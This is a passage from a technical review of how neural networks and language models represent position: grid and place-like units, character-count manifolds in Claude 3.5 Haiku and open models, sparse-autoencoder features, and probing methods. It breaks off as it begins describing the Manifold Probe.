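Without a surround, this is largest at $k = 0$, a uniform pattern with no peaks. The encoding that worked best was a difference of two softmaxes. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. Subtracting one softmax from another therefore cancels the uniform part, and the fastest-growing pattern is a wave. If the surround is twice as wide as the bump, the wavelength is about 6.5 times $\sigma_E$. The programmer's choice of bump width therefore sets the spacing of the grid. In the simulations, the spacing increased with the width of the target. Almost every network had grids of only one spacing, whereas an animal has several sets with different spacings.

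The frequency argument gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for grids. Most networks in the range where grids were possible did not form them. In one dense sweep of that range, only one of 1,086 runs did at least as well as the difference of softmaxes, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly.

This partly conflicts with Cueva and Wei, who also trained on Cartesian coordinates but reported grids. Their noise and activity penalty may explain some of the difference. The choice of measure may explain more, because a rectangular lattice with only a few periods can look grid-like and still score low for 60-degree symmetry.

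Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, questioned a leading theory of why trained networks form grids, and suggested that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin. A more recent review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), is more favourable to the trained networks. It describes several models, including one by Pettersen and colleagues, in which training on path integration produces a module of grid cells (a set with the same spacing and orientation). According to the review, training for an efficient code alone also produces hexagonal grids, but their axes point in different directions until path integration is added. The review also notes that no one has reported a trained model that uses the path-integration mechanism of the older hand-built models, which relies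 on cells that combine grid tuning with direction.

That dispute is mainly about brains. It matters more for probing that networks can track position equally well with quite different tuning curves, so an analyst cannot work out the shape of the curves from the task. Grid-like curves also give the posterior repeated peaks, unless the layer contains units with another spacing or another kind of tuning. This is because a unit with ten regularly spaced peaks cannot distinguish the ten places where it peaks, and other units with the same spacing do not help.

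A grid-like unit does not show that a network learned to navigate. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. Even untrained vision networks can contain place-like units.

### An agent with place fields

*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) does report compact place fields. Its agent learned to find an invisible reward in a virtual maze from first-person images, with one output choosing actions (the actor) and another estimating future reward (the critic). A vision network turned the images into 16 features, each active only about 2.5% of the time. When a feature became active, it started a block of activity that moved along that feature's chain of 71 units, one unit per time step.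 Lin and colleagues fixed the chains in advance and trained only the connections into and out of them.

After training, the units in the chains had localised place fields, which were broader further along the chain. For comparison, Lin and colleagues mapped the units of an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network with learned gates that control what information it keeps, and found no localised fields.

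The comparison is not like for like, because the LSTM agent received dense visual input and the chain agent received sparse input. A feature that is rarely active will tend to be active in only a few places, so some of the localisation was already present before the chains. Nor does the lack of place fields mean that the LSTM was bad at the task. With dense input it reached the goal in 93% of episodes, against 86% for the chain agent with sparse input. (With sparse input the LSTM managed only 56%.)

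Each unit in a chain acts as a timer, so the fortieth unit becomes active a fixed number of steps after its feature appeared, wherever the agent has gone since. It has a place field only because the trained agent takes much the same route each time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that activity late in a chain stays informative only on consistent paths. The fields also shifted after the researchers moved the reward, even though the maze had not changed. Tuning curves fitted before the move would therefore model the later activations poorly.

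There is some evidence that spatial tuning helped the agent navigate. Lin and colleagues scrambled the output weights of 32 units in the first layer after the chains. The agent did as well as before when these were the units that carried the least information about position. When they were the units that carried the most, its success rate fell by only 4.9%, but its average route grew from 1,065 frames to 2,794.

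### Transformers with learned position encodings

A transformer combines information from different parts of its input through attention. It compares the current item's query vector with each earlier item's key vector, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the earlier items' value vectors. Attention doesn't account for order, so a transformer also needs a position encoding. In the original design, this is a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that marks each item's place in the sequence.

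Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, replaced the fixed pattern with an encoding that the model updates as it moves:

$$e_{t+1} = \sigma(e_t W_a)$$

Here $W_a$ is a learned matrix for the action $a$, such as a step north, and $\sigma$ is an activation function. They also computed the queries and keys from these encodings alone and the values from the observations alone. The model moved around grids of locations with randomly assigned observations and had to predict the next observation. For example, if it starts at a cat and goes north, east, south and west, it should predict the cat again. Since the observations changed from one environment to the next, the model could only do this by learning how the moves combine.

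Some of the learned encodings had grid-like maps and others had bands. Whittington and colleagues treat a grid score of 0.3 to 0.5 as the usual standard for a grid cell, but Schaeffer and colleagues used a much higher threshold of 0.8, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly. Like Cueva and Wei, Whittington and colleagues penalised large activations during training.

The place-like units in this model are the attention weights. Each stored memory has one weight, which is large when the current encoding resembles the encoding from the place where the model stored that memory. If the resemblance falls with distance, the weight peaks around that place. The softmax sharpens the peak, since a larger weight on one memory means smaller weights on the others. The model also does not store duplicate memories, so they do not accumulate at one spot. Place-like tuning therefore follows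 almost directly from the design. In a new environment the peaks move to unrelated places, as the fields of many real place cells do.

Whittington and colleagues showed that a modified transformer can have grid-like and place-like units, but this gives little reason to expect such units in the activations that most language-model probes take as input. An ordinary language model has no learned matrix for a step north, and its attention weights are not coordinates of the residual stream.

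### A language model on a text grid

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) looked for such units in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 units. The model had to guide an agent to a goal on a 5-by-5 grid by answering up, down, left or right. Martorell described the same situations in six formats: two that gave coordinates, two that laid out the grid in symbols or words, and two in prose. A unit that tracks the agent's position, and not just the wording of the prompt, should do so in all six formats.

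Each format had 50 trials of 3 to 10 moves, giving between 150 and 500 observations. Martorell recorded every unit as the model produced the first token of its decision. A separate linear regression for each unit tested whether its activation predicted a feature of the agent's position, such as its x coordinate or whether it was in a particular cell. With so many units, some will pass an ordinary significance test by chance, so the study used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for the x coordinate was 0.05 divided by 131,072, or about four in ten million. For individual cells it was 25 times lower.

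| Feature of the agent's position | Units significant in all six formats |
|---|---|
| In one particular cell | 0 |
| x coordinate | 448 |
| y coordinate | 258 |
| On the border of the grid | 373 |

The 448 units are only 0.3% of the total, but far more than Martorell found after shuffling the unit numbers between formats. Within a single format, over half the units in some layers correlated with a feature. Martorell thinks most of these correlations reflect the text, since similar positions produce similar prompts.

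Martorell suggests from the zero in the first row that the model does not represent position by recognising specific locations, as place cells do, but the test is too weak to establish this. The agent was in each cell for only about 6 to 20 observations per format on average, and a unit had to pass a very strict threshold six times. The test on the x coordinate can also miss place-like units, because a unit with a symmetric bump over the middle column has no linear correlation with x. A unit with a bump over the centre of the grid would instead have a negative correlation in the last row, so some of the 373 border units may be place-like.

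The positive results also have problems. The agent's next move depends partly on x, because it never needs to go left from the leftmost column or right from the rightmost. Since the recordings come from the moment of decision, a unit that reflects the coming move would also correlate with x. Successive positions within a trial are not independent, which makes the p-values too small. The rule for combining formats requires only that each correlation be significant, so a unit could rise with x in one format, fall with x in another, and still count.

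Results for whole layers also suggest that the model represents position differently in different formats. Martorell trained linear probes to predict the full grid from a layer's activations. At the last layer, the probes did significantly better than a shuffled baseline only when tested on the format they were trained on. Silencing the units that correlated with the agent's position in all six formats did not visibly hurt performance. The model reached the goal in 62% of 50 trials with those units silenced, compared with 59% of 100 trials when intact. With so few trials, a drop of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

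### Why single units may be the wrong thing to examine

Looking for place-like units assumes that each coordinate of a layer is a natural object, as a cell is. In a residual stream this is doubtful. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices of weights. Let $R$ be a rotation, so that $R^\top R = I$. Replace each activation vector $a$ with $Ra$, replace each reading matrix $W$ with $WR^\top$, and rotate whatever the components write by $R$ as well. Each component then receives

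$$(WR^\top)(Ra) = Wa$$

which is exactly what it received before. The network gives the same output for every input. (LLaMA models also rescale the stream before each reading, but the scale depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, and the reading weights can absorb the fixed factor for each coordinate.)

The tuning curves do change, because each new unit is a mixture of the old ones:

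$$f'_i(x) = \sum_j R_{ij} f_j(x)$$

Take two units with Gaussian bumps $f_1$ and $f_2$ of height 1 and width 10, centred at positions 30 and 70. A rotation by 45 degrees (with one sign flipped, which makes no difference here) replaces them with their scaled sum and difference:

| Position | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
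| 30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 70 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 90 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The sum has two peaks, and the difference has a peak and a trough. An analyst counting place-like units would find two in the first network and none in the second, although the two networks behave identically. The distance between the activation vectors for any two positions is also the same in both networks, so the representation manifold differs only in orientation.

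The same problem affects the 448 units in LLaMA. If the activations in all six formats move along one shared direction as x increases, the units with the largest weights in that direction will tend to correlate with x in every format, and shuffling the unit numbers will destroy the overlap. This would also happen after a random rotation, but with different units. The excess over the shuffled control is therefore evidence for a shared direction, but it does not show that individual units have a special role.

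Single units are more natural to study where a network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, because rotating the units before that function would change the result. Cueva and Wei's network does this, as do the hidden layers inside a transformer's feedforward blocks.

### What rotation does to a tuning-based probe

A Gaussian likelihood with a full covariance matrix is unaffected by the choice of axes. After the rotation, the predicted activations are $Rf(x)$ and the noise covariance is $R\Sigma R^\top$, whose inverse is $R\Sigma^{-1}R^\top$. The misfit at position $x$ becomes

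$$(Ra - Rf(x))^\top R\Sigma^{-1}R^\top (Ra - Rf(x)) = (a - f(x))^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a - f(x))$$

so every position keeps its log-likelihood, and with the same prior the posterior is the same too. The fitting steps also carry over. Ridge regression with one penalty for all units gives rotated curves when the activations are rotated, and the covariance of the residuals rotates with them.

A likelihood that treats the units as independent doesn't have this protection. Suppose the noise in the two bump units is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and that both units have an activation of 0.7. At position 30 the predicted activations are 1 and 0, which gives a log-likelihood of −7.2, leaving out constants. At position 70 the predictions are 0 and 1, and the log-likelihood falls to −25.0 because the larger error is now in the less noisy unit. The odds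 favor position 30 by about 50 million to one.

After the rotation, the covariance matrix is

$$R\Sigma R^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & -0.04 \\ -0.04 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

Keeping only the diagonal gives both units a variance of 0.05 and discards the information that one of the original units was more reliable. Both positions now have a log-likelihood of −5.8, so the probe can no longer distinguish between them.

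In a real residual stream, nobody knows in advance which axes, if any, make the noise independent, so a shortcut for estimating a large covariance matrix is safe only if it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Two such shortcuts are reducing the activations to their leading principal components, which rotate with the data, and shrinking the estimated covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix. Keeping only the diagonal does depend on the axes, as does the structured covariance from the tilt-illusion work, which gives each unit a private noise level.

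Trained residual streams appear to have some special axes. In many large transformers, a few coordinates take values far larger than the others on almost every input, whereas a random rotation would spread those values across all the coordinates. One likely cause is the usual optimiser, Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately, so training depends on the axes even where the finished computation does not. The small sets of BERT units that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found may be further evidence of special axes, although a search for the best units could also do well in a rotated layer.

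An analyst can test whether the network's own axes matter for position by applying several random rotations to the recorded activations and recounting the place-like units after each one. A large drop in the count would be evidence that they do. If the count stays about the same, there is no reason to prefer the original coordinates to other directions, including sparse features, which can have tuning curves of their own.

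## Do learned features and directions have smooth tuning where units do not?

In one well-studied case, they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how far along a line of text it is, and the sparse features that represent this position have tuning curves much like those of place cells on a narrow track. The evidence is more mixed for other ordered variables and for real places.

### Counting the characters in a line

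Many documents have lines of a fixed width, and a language model that continues such a document has to predict where each line will end. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the number of characters since the last line break from token lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studies how Haiku does this. The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku gave most of the correct breaks a high probability.

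They then searched a dictionary of 10 million features for ones that vary with the character count. The dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. For each feature, they computed a tuning curve over counts from 1 to 150. Ten features varied strongly and smoothly with the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts two features were active together. The curves widen as the count grows, so the features distinguish 10 from 15 characters better than 110 from 115. Animals' sense of number similarly loses precision as numbers grow.

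The same pattern appears in the mean activations, which are computed without the dictionary. When the residual stream after an early layer is averaged at each of the 150 counts, six principal components capture 95% of the variance among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve, rather like a helix. The ten features together reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

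The researchers also trained a classifier with 150 probes, one direction per count. Six components capture 82% of the variance among the probes' weights, and the classifier's root mean squared error is 5 characters. A single linear probe had an $R^2$ of 0.985. If the text was spread evenly over the 28 widths, that corresponds to a typical error of about 4 characters, so the linear probe was about as accurate as the classifier. Its score alone would not have revealed that the representation is far from straight.

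The researchers began with one-dimensional regression probes alone and made little progress, partly because they had not separated the current count from the line width, which the model represents mainly at the line breaks. They identified which variables to probe for by looking at the sparse features.

### Interventions on the count

The researchers ran two tests of whether the model uses this curve. In the first, they set the leading components of the count to zero in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size had little effect.

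The second test was finer. In one prompt, with lines of at most 50 characters, the last line had reached 42 characters and the natural next word was "aluminum", which no longer fitted. The researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count 6 characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. Changing $c$ changed whether the model broke the line, even when the change was confined to the six dimensions of the curve. This is good evidence that the model uses the count, although the substitution test covers only one prompt.

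The researchers also traced how later parts of the model use the curve. Certain attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. In the residual stream, the directions for the two quantities are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Each head's query and key matrices rotate them so that a count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head of this kind gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, and the model resolves the ambiguity by summing the outputs of several heads with different offsets. This rotation would not work if the count lay along one direction, because a linear map cannot slide a straight line along itself as a rotation slides a circle.

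The count also depends on context, which could mislead a probe. In listings of changes to code, the string "@@" marks where a line's content may start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prose prompt, some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to "@@", and the model became less likely to break the line where it should. Tuning curves fitted to ordinary prose would probably also give a wrong count on such prompts.

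### Ringing

Each of the 150 probes responds most strongly at its own count and less at neighbouring counts, but further away its response rises again to a faint second peak on each side. The researchers call this ringing, a term from signal processing. The cosine similarities between pairs of average activations, and between pairs of feature directions, show the same pattern. Neighbouring counts are similar, more distant counts point partly in opposite directions, and counts even further away are slightly similar again.

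Ringing occurs when many positions are represented in few dimensions. Suppose each position on a circle should have a vector similar to its neighbours' vectors and orthogonal to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. With only a few dimensions, the best approximation keeps only the largest components of the similarity pattern. On a circle, these components are harmonics, which are waves that fit a whole number of times around it. A narrow peak needs many harmonics, so removing the higher ones leaves ripples.

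With three harmonics of equal strength, each angle $\theta$ has a vector in six dimensions:

$$v(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \cos 3\theta,\ \sin 3\theta)$$

Every such vector has length 1, and the similarity of two of them depends only on the angle $\delta$ between the positions:

$$s(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\cos\delta + \cos 2\delta + \cos 3\delta)$$

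| $\delta$ in degrees | $\cos\delta$ | $\cos 2\delta$ | $\cos 3\delta$ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0.26 | −0.87 | −0.71 | −0.44 |
| 127 | −0.60 | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 180 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

Similarity falls from 1 to its lowest value near 75 degrees. It rises to just above zero near 127 degrees, where the third harmonic has completed a full cycle, and then falls to −0.33 at 180 degrees.

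A character count runs along a line rather than around a circle, and its curves widen, so the example is only approximate. Still, the researchers found that harmonics explain at most 10 percentage points less of the variance of Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The ringing also strengthens over the first four layers as the main peak narrows.

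Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a reason why some representations consist of harmonics in the first place. They study words that lie on a continuum, such as months and years. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mostly on the time between them, and hardly on which months they are. Karkada and colleagues prove that simple word embeddings trained on statistics with this symmetry place the months on a closed curve made of harmonics. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by $\sigma$ on a circle of circumference 2, the squared strength of harmonic $n$ is proportional to

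$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}$$

They find closely matching curves in large language models. Their theory concerns the statistics of words, so it does not directly explain a count that the model must compute from token lengths.

In the formula, side peaks depend on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is small, the first few harmonics are almost equally strong, as in the table, and side peaks appear. If $\sigma$ is large, their squared strengths are close to 1, 1/4 and 1/9, and similarity falls steadily from 1 to −0.63 at 180 degrees. A curve can therefore bend through several dimensions without producing side peaks.

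The harmonics also help explain why a linear probe can do well on a bent curve, since a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line over a limited range. When Karkada and colleagues used a linear probe to decode the year from the embeddings of year words, each extra harmonic made the estimate finer, until the probe had about as many dimensions as training examples and began to overfit.

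### What ringing does to a single-peaked model

Suppose an analyst measures the activation along the direction $v(0)$ and models its tuning curve as a single Gaussian bump on a constant baseline. The best-fitting bump has a standard deviation of about 24 degrees and accounts for about 89% of the curve's variation. The remaining ripple has a typical size of 0.14, and the probe's noise estimate will include it. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the analyst will estimate 0.17, and the posterior will usually be too broad.

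The analyst loses more information by assuming the curve never goes below zero, as a place cell's firing rate never does. An activation of −0.44 along $v(0)$ means the position is about 75 degrees away on one side or the other. With a model that has a single positive bump, the analyst can infer only that the position is far from the peak, which covers most of the circle.

Similarity is also an unreliable measure of closeness. A position 127 degrees away has a higher similarity than one 75 degrees away, so ranking positions by similarity puts them in the wrong order. Choosing the most similar position works better, since the main peak is much higher than the side peaks. This also protects Haiku's attention heads, because the softmax gives most of the weight to the largest match.

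The regression on basis functions described earlier avoids the problem if the basis is flexible enough. On this circle, sines and cosines up to the third harmonic would fit the tuning curve exactly. Methods that learn the curve from the data don't require choosing a basis in advance.

Ringing may also explain why sparse features look more like place cells than the probe directions do. A sparse feature's activation cannot be negative, and many autoencoders also set small positive values to zero. Applying both steps to the curve in the table removes the troughs and the side peak, leaving a single bump that extends about 45 degrees on each side.

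### The same count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats much of the study on open-weight models. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150-character lines and fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer of seven models.

| Model | Best layer | $R^2$ at that layer | Variance of the mean activations in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
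| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Most of these models have both the smooth curve and the place-like features. T-Tech ranked the features of existing sparse autoencoders by how much their average activation varied with the character count. One of the top five in Llama peaks near 62 characters, and one in Gemma-2 peaks near 69. In both models, the peaks of the top 20 features cover nearly the whole line. The features in GPT-2 are less orderly, and more of their activity is near the ends of the line.

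The signal peaks later in the open models than in Haiku, where the linear probe already reached an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1. Their best layer is never one of the first two, and the median is layer 6. T-Tech does not establish why. This $R^2$ measures how well a straight direction fits, so a linear probe may do best at a different layer from the one where the curve distinguishes the counts most sharply.

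The scores also predict behaviour poorly. Pythia-160m has a higher $R^2$ than Pythia-410m, but it predicts only 36% of the line breaks correctly, against 64% for the larger model. Gemma-3-4B has one of the lowest scores, but T-Tech found that the Gemma-3 models predict between 64% and 75% of the breaks correctly. T-Tech did not intervene on the activations to test whether the models use the count.

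In the first two components the curve turns steadily, and in the three strongest models a full turn takes about 155 positions, close to the line width of 150. This match is less informative than it seems, because every line had the same maximum width and a curve that makes one turn over whatever range the data cover would give the same number. One would have to repeat the measurement with other widths to tell the difference.

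In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added a small set of trainable weights to Llama-3.1-8B and trained them only to move the average activation for each count towards an idealised helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The model's average error in placing a break fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct output.

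This suggests that the helix matters to the model's behaviour, but the training changed more than the helix. Todd and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions such as which month comes four months after June, where training the geometry raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. Copying only the improved geometry into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3%, while copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. For line breaks, too, they report that patching in an ideal geometry did not help as much as training.

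### Other ordered variables

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tests whether the same kind of tuning appears for bracket depth, Python indentation, table row and column, and the magnitude of a number (its digit count). It covers two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, but only the Gemma models have suitable sparse autoencoders. For each variable, the study takes the 20 features whose average activation varies most with the value. It then counts the selective features, which have a peak more than three times their mean, and the monotonic features, which rise or fall across nearly the whole range of values.

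Bracket depth gives the most orderly result. In the smaller Gemma model, 15 of the 20 features are selective at the best layer and 4 are monotonic. For magnitude, 12 are selective, but none is monotonic at any layer examined in either model. The study describes these tuning curves as erratic, with no clear progression from small numbers to large ones. A probe that assumes broad tuning bumps would model such features poorly, but a linear probe still recovered some of the information, with an $R^2$ between 0.54 and 0.69 on held-out numbers.

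The result for brackets is weaker than the feature counts suggest. The depth probe scored at least 99% on its training data but only 53 to 57% on new data, where guessing among 11 depths would give 9%. In the smaller Gemma model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and depth 0 is distinct, so most of the curve separates text outside brackets from text inside them. Table columns give better evidence for a smooth code, since the probes score at least 98% on new data and one component accounts for over 90% of the variance between columns.

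According to the study, a variable gets a clean curve when the model can compute it from the current token alone. This explanation does not fit the character count, which depends on every token since the last line break. It does not really fit bracket depth either, because an opening bracket is the same token at depth 2 and at depth 7.

The feature counts also do not measure smoothness. A jagged curve with one tall spike counts as selective, whereas a broad, smooth bump may count as neither selective nor monotonic. For a tuning-based probe, it would be more useful to fit a smooth curve to each feature's activations on half of the inputs and measure how well the curve predicts the activations on the other half.

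The study tested how concentrated the information is by replacing an activation's three leading components with those from an input with a different value. The probes' accuracy fell sharply, for example from 92% to 18% for table columns in the smaller Gemma model. Replacing three random directions made almost no difference. The test shows which directions the probes rely on but, as the study notes, not whether the model's own output depends on them.

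### How a sparse autoencoder divides a curve

A place-like feature need not correspond to a separate part of the network. A sparse autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, so it may assign different features to different stretches of a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies this division in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B by training five types of sparse autoencoder and using prompts that vary one quantity, such as a temperature, an age or a year.

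An autoencoder can represent a curve in three ways. In capture, one small group of features spans the whole curve, and the same features are active everywhere along it. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch, and few are active together. In dilution, a mixture of the two, many redundant features overlap and no small group accounts for the curve. The autoencoders tested mostly produced dilution. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a curve even when there were already many more features than dimensions in the curve.

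Many of the features still had smooth, local tuning curves, but some had several peaks. On the curve for years, most of the autoencoders learned features for the decade and features for the last digit, which become active every ten years. Like a grid cell, a last-digit feature is ambiguous, since it does not distinguish 1917 from 1927. These features probably result from how the model tokenizes numbers. Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into "198" and "7", so the last token of the year, where the activation is taken, contains only the final digit.

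The division also varies between autoencoders. When Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoders, individual features matched poorly, but the geometry that the features jointly described on a given curve matched well. In Haiku, by contrast, dictionaries of different sizes produced character-count features with very similar tuning curves. The two findings are compatible, because Bhalla and colleagues varied the type of autoencoder as well as the dictionary size. Even in Haiku, some features split further. Three cover roughly the same 20 to 45 characters, but one is active for all line widths, one responds more strongly on wide lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of the line.

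For a tuning-based probe, it is therefore safer to model the curve in the residual stream than any one feature. An analyst can fit tuning curves to the leading components of the mean activations. These components do not depend on an autoencoder and, unlike single units, keep their tuning when the layer is rotated. An analyst who uses sparse features should include the whole group that covers the curve in the likelihood, with a covariance that accounts for overlap between the features.

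### Measuring smoothness over real places

Places on a map don't form a tidy sequence, so it is harder to judge by eye whether a feature's activation varies smoothly over them. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, borrow a statistic from geography. Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, and the usual measure is Moran's $I$:

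$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(a_i - \bar a)(a_j - \bar a)}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation for place $i$, $\bar a$ is the average over all $N$ places, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is positive if places $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and zero otherwise. A pair of neighbours adds to $I$ if their activations are both above average or both below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. With no spatial pattern, the expected value of $I$ is $-1/(N-1)$, which is very close to zero for thousands of places.

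Six places in a row, each a neighbour of the next, show what the statistic can and cannot detect:

| Pattern | Activations | Moran's $I$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.6 |
| Jump at a border | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 |
| Single bump | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 0.3 |
| Alternating | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | −1.0 |

The steady rise and the jump have the same Moran's $I$. The statistic measures how much neighbours resemble each other, so it does not distinguish a smooth tuning curve from a feature that switches on at a border. This matters for a tuning-based probe because broad bumps fit the steady rise but not the jump.

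De Sabbata and colleagues gave the language model Mistral-7B the names of about 20,000 places in the UK, Italy and four US states around New York. They recorded 12,288 units, 4,096 in each of three layers. Of these, 1,841 (15%) had an $I$ of at least 0.3 with a p-value below 0.01. Many of these 1,841 units respond to unrelated regions. One has high values in New York State and Northern Ireland, and its values rise from north to south in Italy.

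De Sabbata and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the middle layer, and only 67 features, or 0.2%, passed the same test. However, 99.53% of the features were zero for every place. Of the roughly 154 that were ever active, about 44% passed, so the low overall percentage doesn't show that features are less spatial than units. The comparison is still rough, because the units come from three layers and the features from one. An autoencoder that uses so few of its features has also not learned a very good decomposition, as they acknowledge.

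A more serious problem is that places in the same region shared part of their prompt. To distinguish Verona in Italy from Verona in New Jersey, for example, each prompt gave the place's name followed by its country within the UK, its Italian province or its US state. De Sabbata and colleagues then averaged the activations over all the tokens in the prompt, including the shared ones. This would make neighbours similar even if the model did not represent their locations. One of the features in the paper marks Wales, a name that appeared in every Welsh prompt.

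Another feature is harder to explain this way. It is active across the whole of southern Italy and almost inactive elsewhere, although the prompts named only provinces and never the south. The model has apparently learned to group these provinces together. Moran's $I$ cannot show whether the feature fades gradually towards the north or stops at a provincial border, but a plot of its activation against latitude could.

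## Can the tuning functions be learned instead of assumed?

A ridge probe assumes that position lies along a straight line in activation space, and a tuning-based probe assumes a set of bumps, waves or splines. Two newer methods infer more of this structure from the data. The Manifold Probe learns which functions of position a layer's activations can predict. Linear field probes use a separate direction for each region of the variable, and the analyst then checks whether those directions change smoothly across regions. Both methods refine a 2023 result that needed only ridge regression.

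### Latitude, longitude and dates in Llama-2

Before 2023, researchers had recovered the rough relative positions of a few hundred well-known cities from word embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to recover the coordinates or dates of about 187,000 names, in six lists, from the activations of Llama-2. They tried to keep names that a model might know, for example by dropping places from the world list if their Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. They fitted a ridge probe at every layer. These are the held-out $R^2$ scores at 60% of each model's depth:

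| List | Names | Target | 7b | 13b | 70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
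| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference. The Pythia models did much worse, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose the model has one direction for each country and nothing finer. A probe could then multiply each country's direction by that country's average latitude and add up the results. It would place Lille and Lyon at the same latitude but still score well on a world map. The geography would come from the probe's training labels instead of the model.

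To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out and measured the proximity error. A place's proximity error is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is, so random guessing gives 0.5. In Llama-2-7b, the average error was 0.071 for countries in the training data and 0.170 for countries left out. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space, since broader features such as "in Scandinavia" could produce the same result.

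Another of their results suggests that the model's own coordinates are a nonlinear transformation of latitude and longitude. They fitted probes to only the leading principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than $R^2$. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, so a few components were enough to order places roughly, but predicting the distances between them accurately took many more. A probe that learns its own function of latitude would not have to undo this transformation.

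### How the Manifold Probe works

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, turns this idea into a method. The starting assumption is that an activation vector is a sum of two parts:

$$a = \phi(x) + \eta$$

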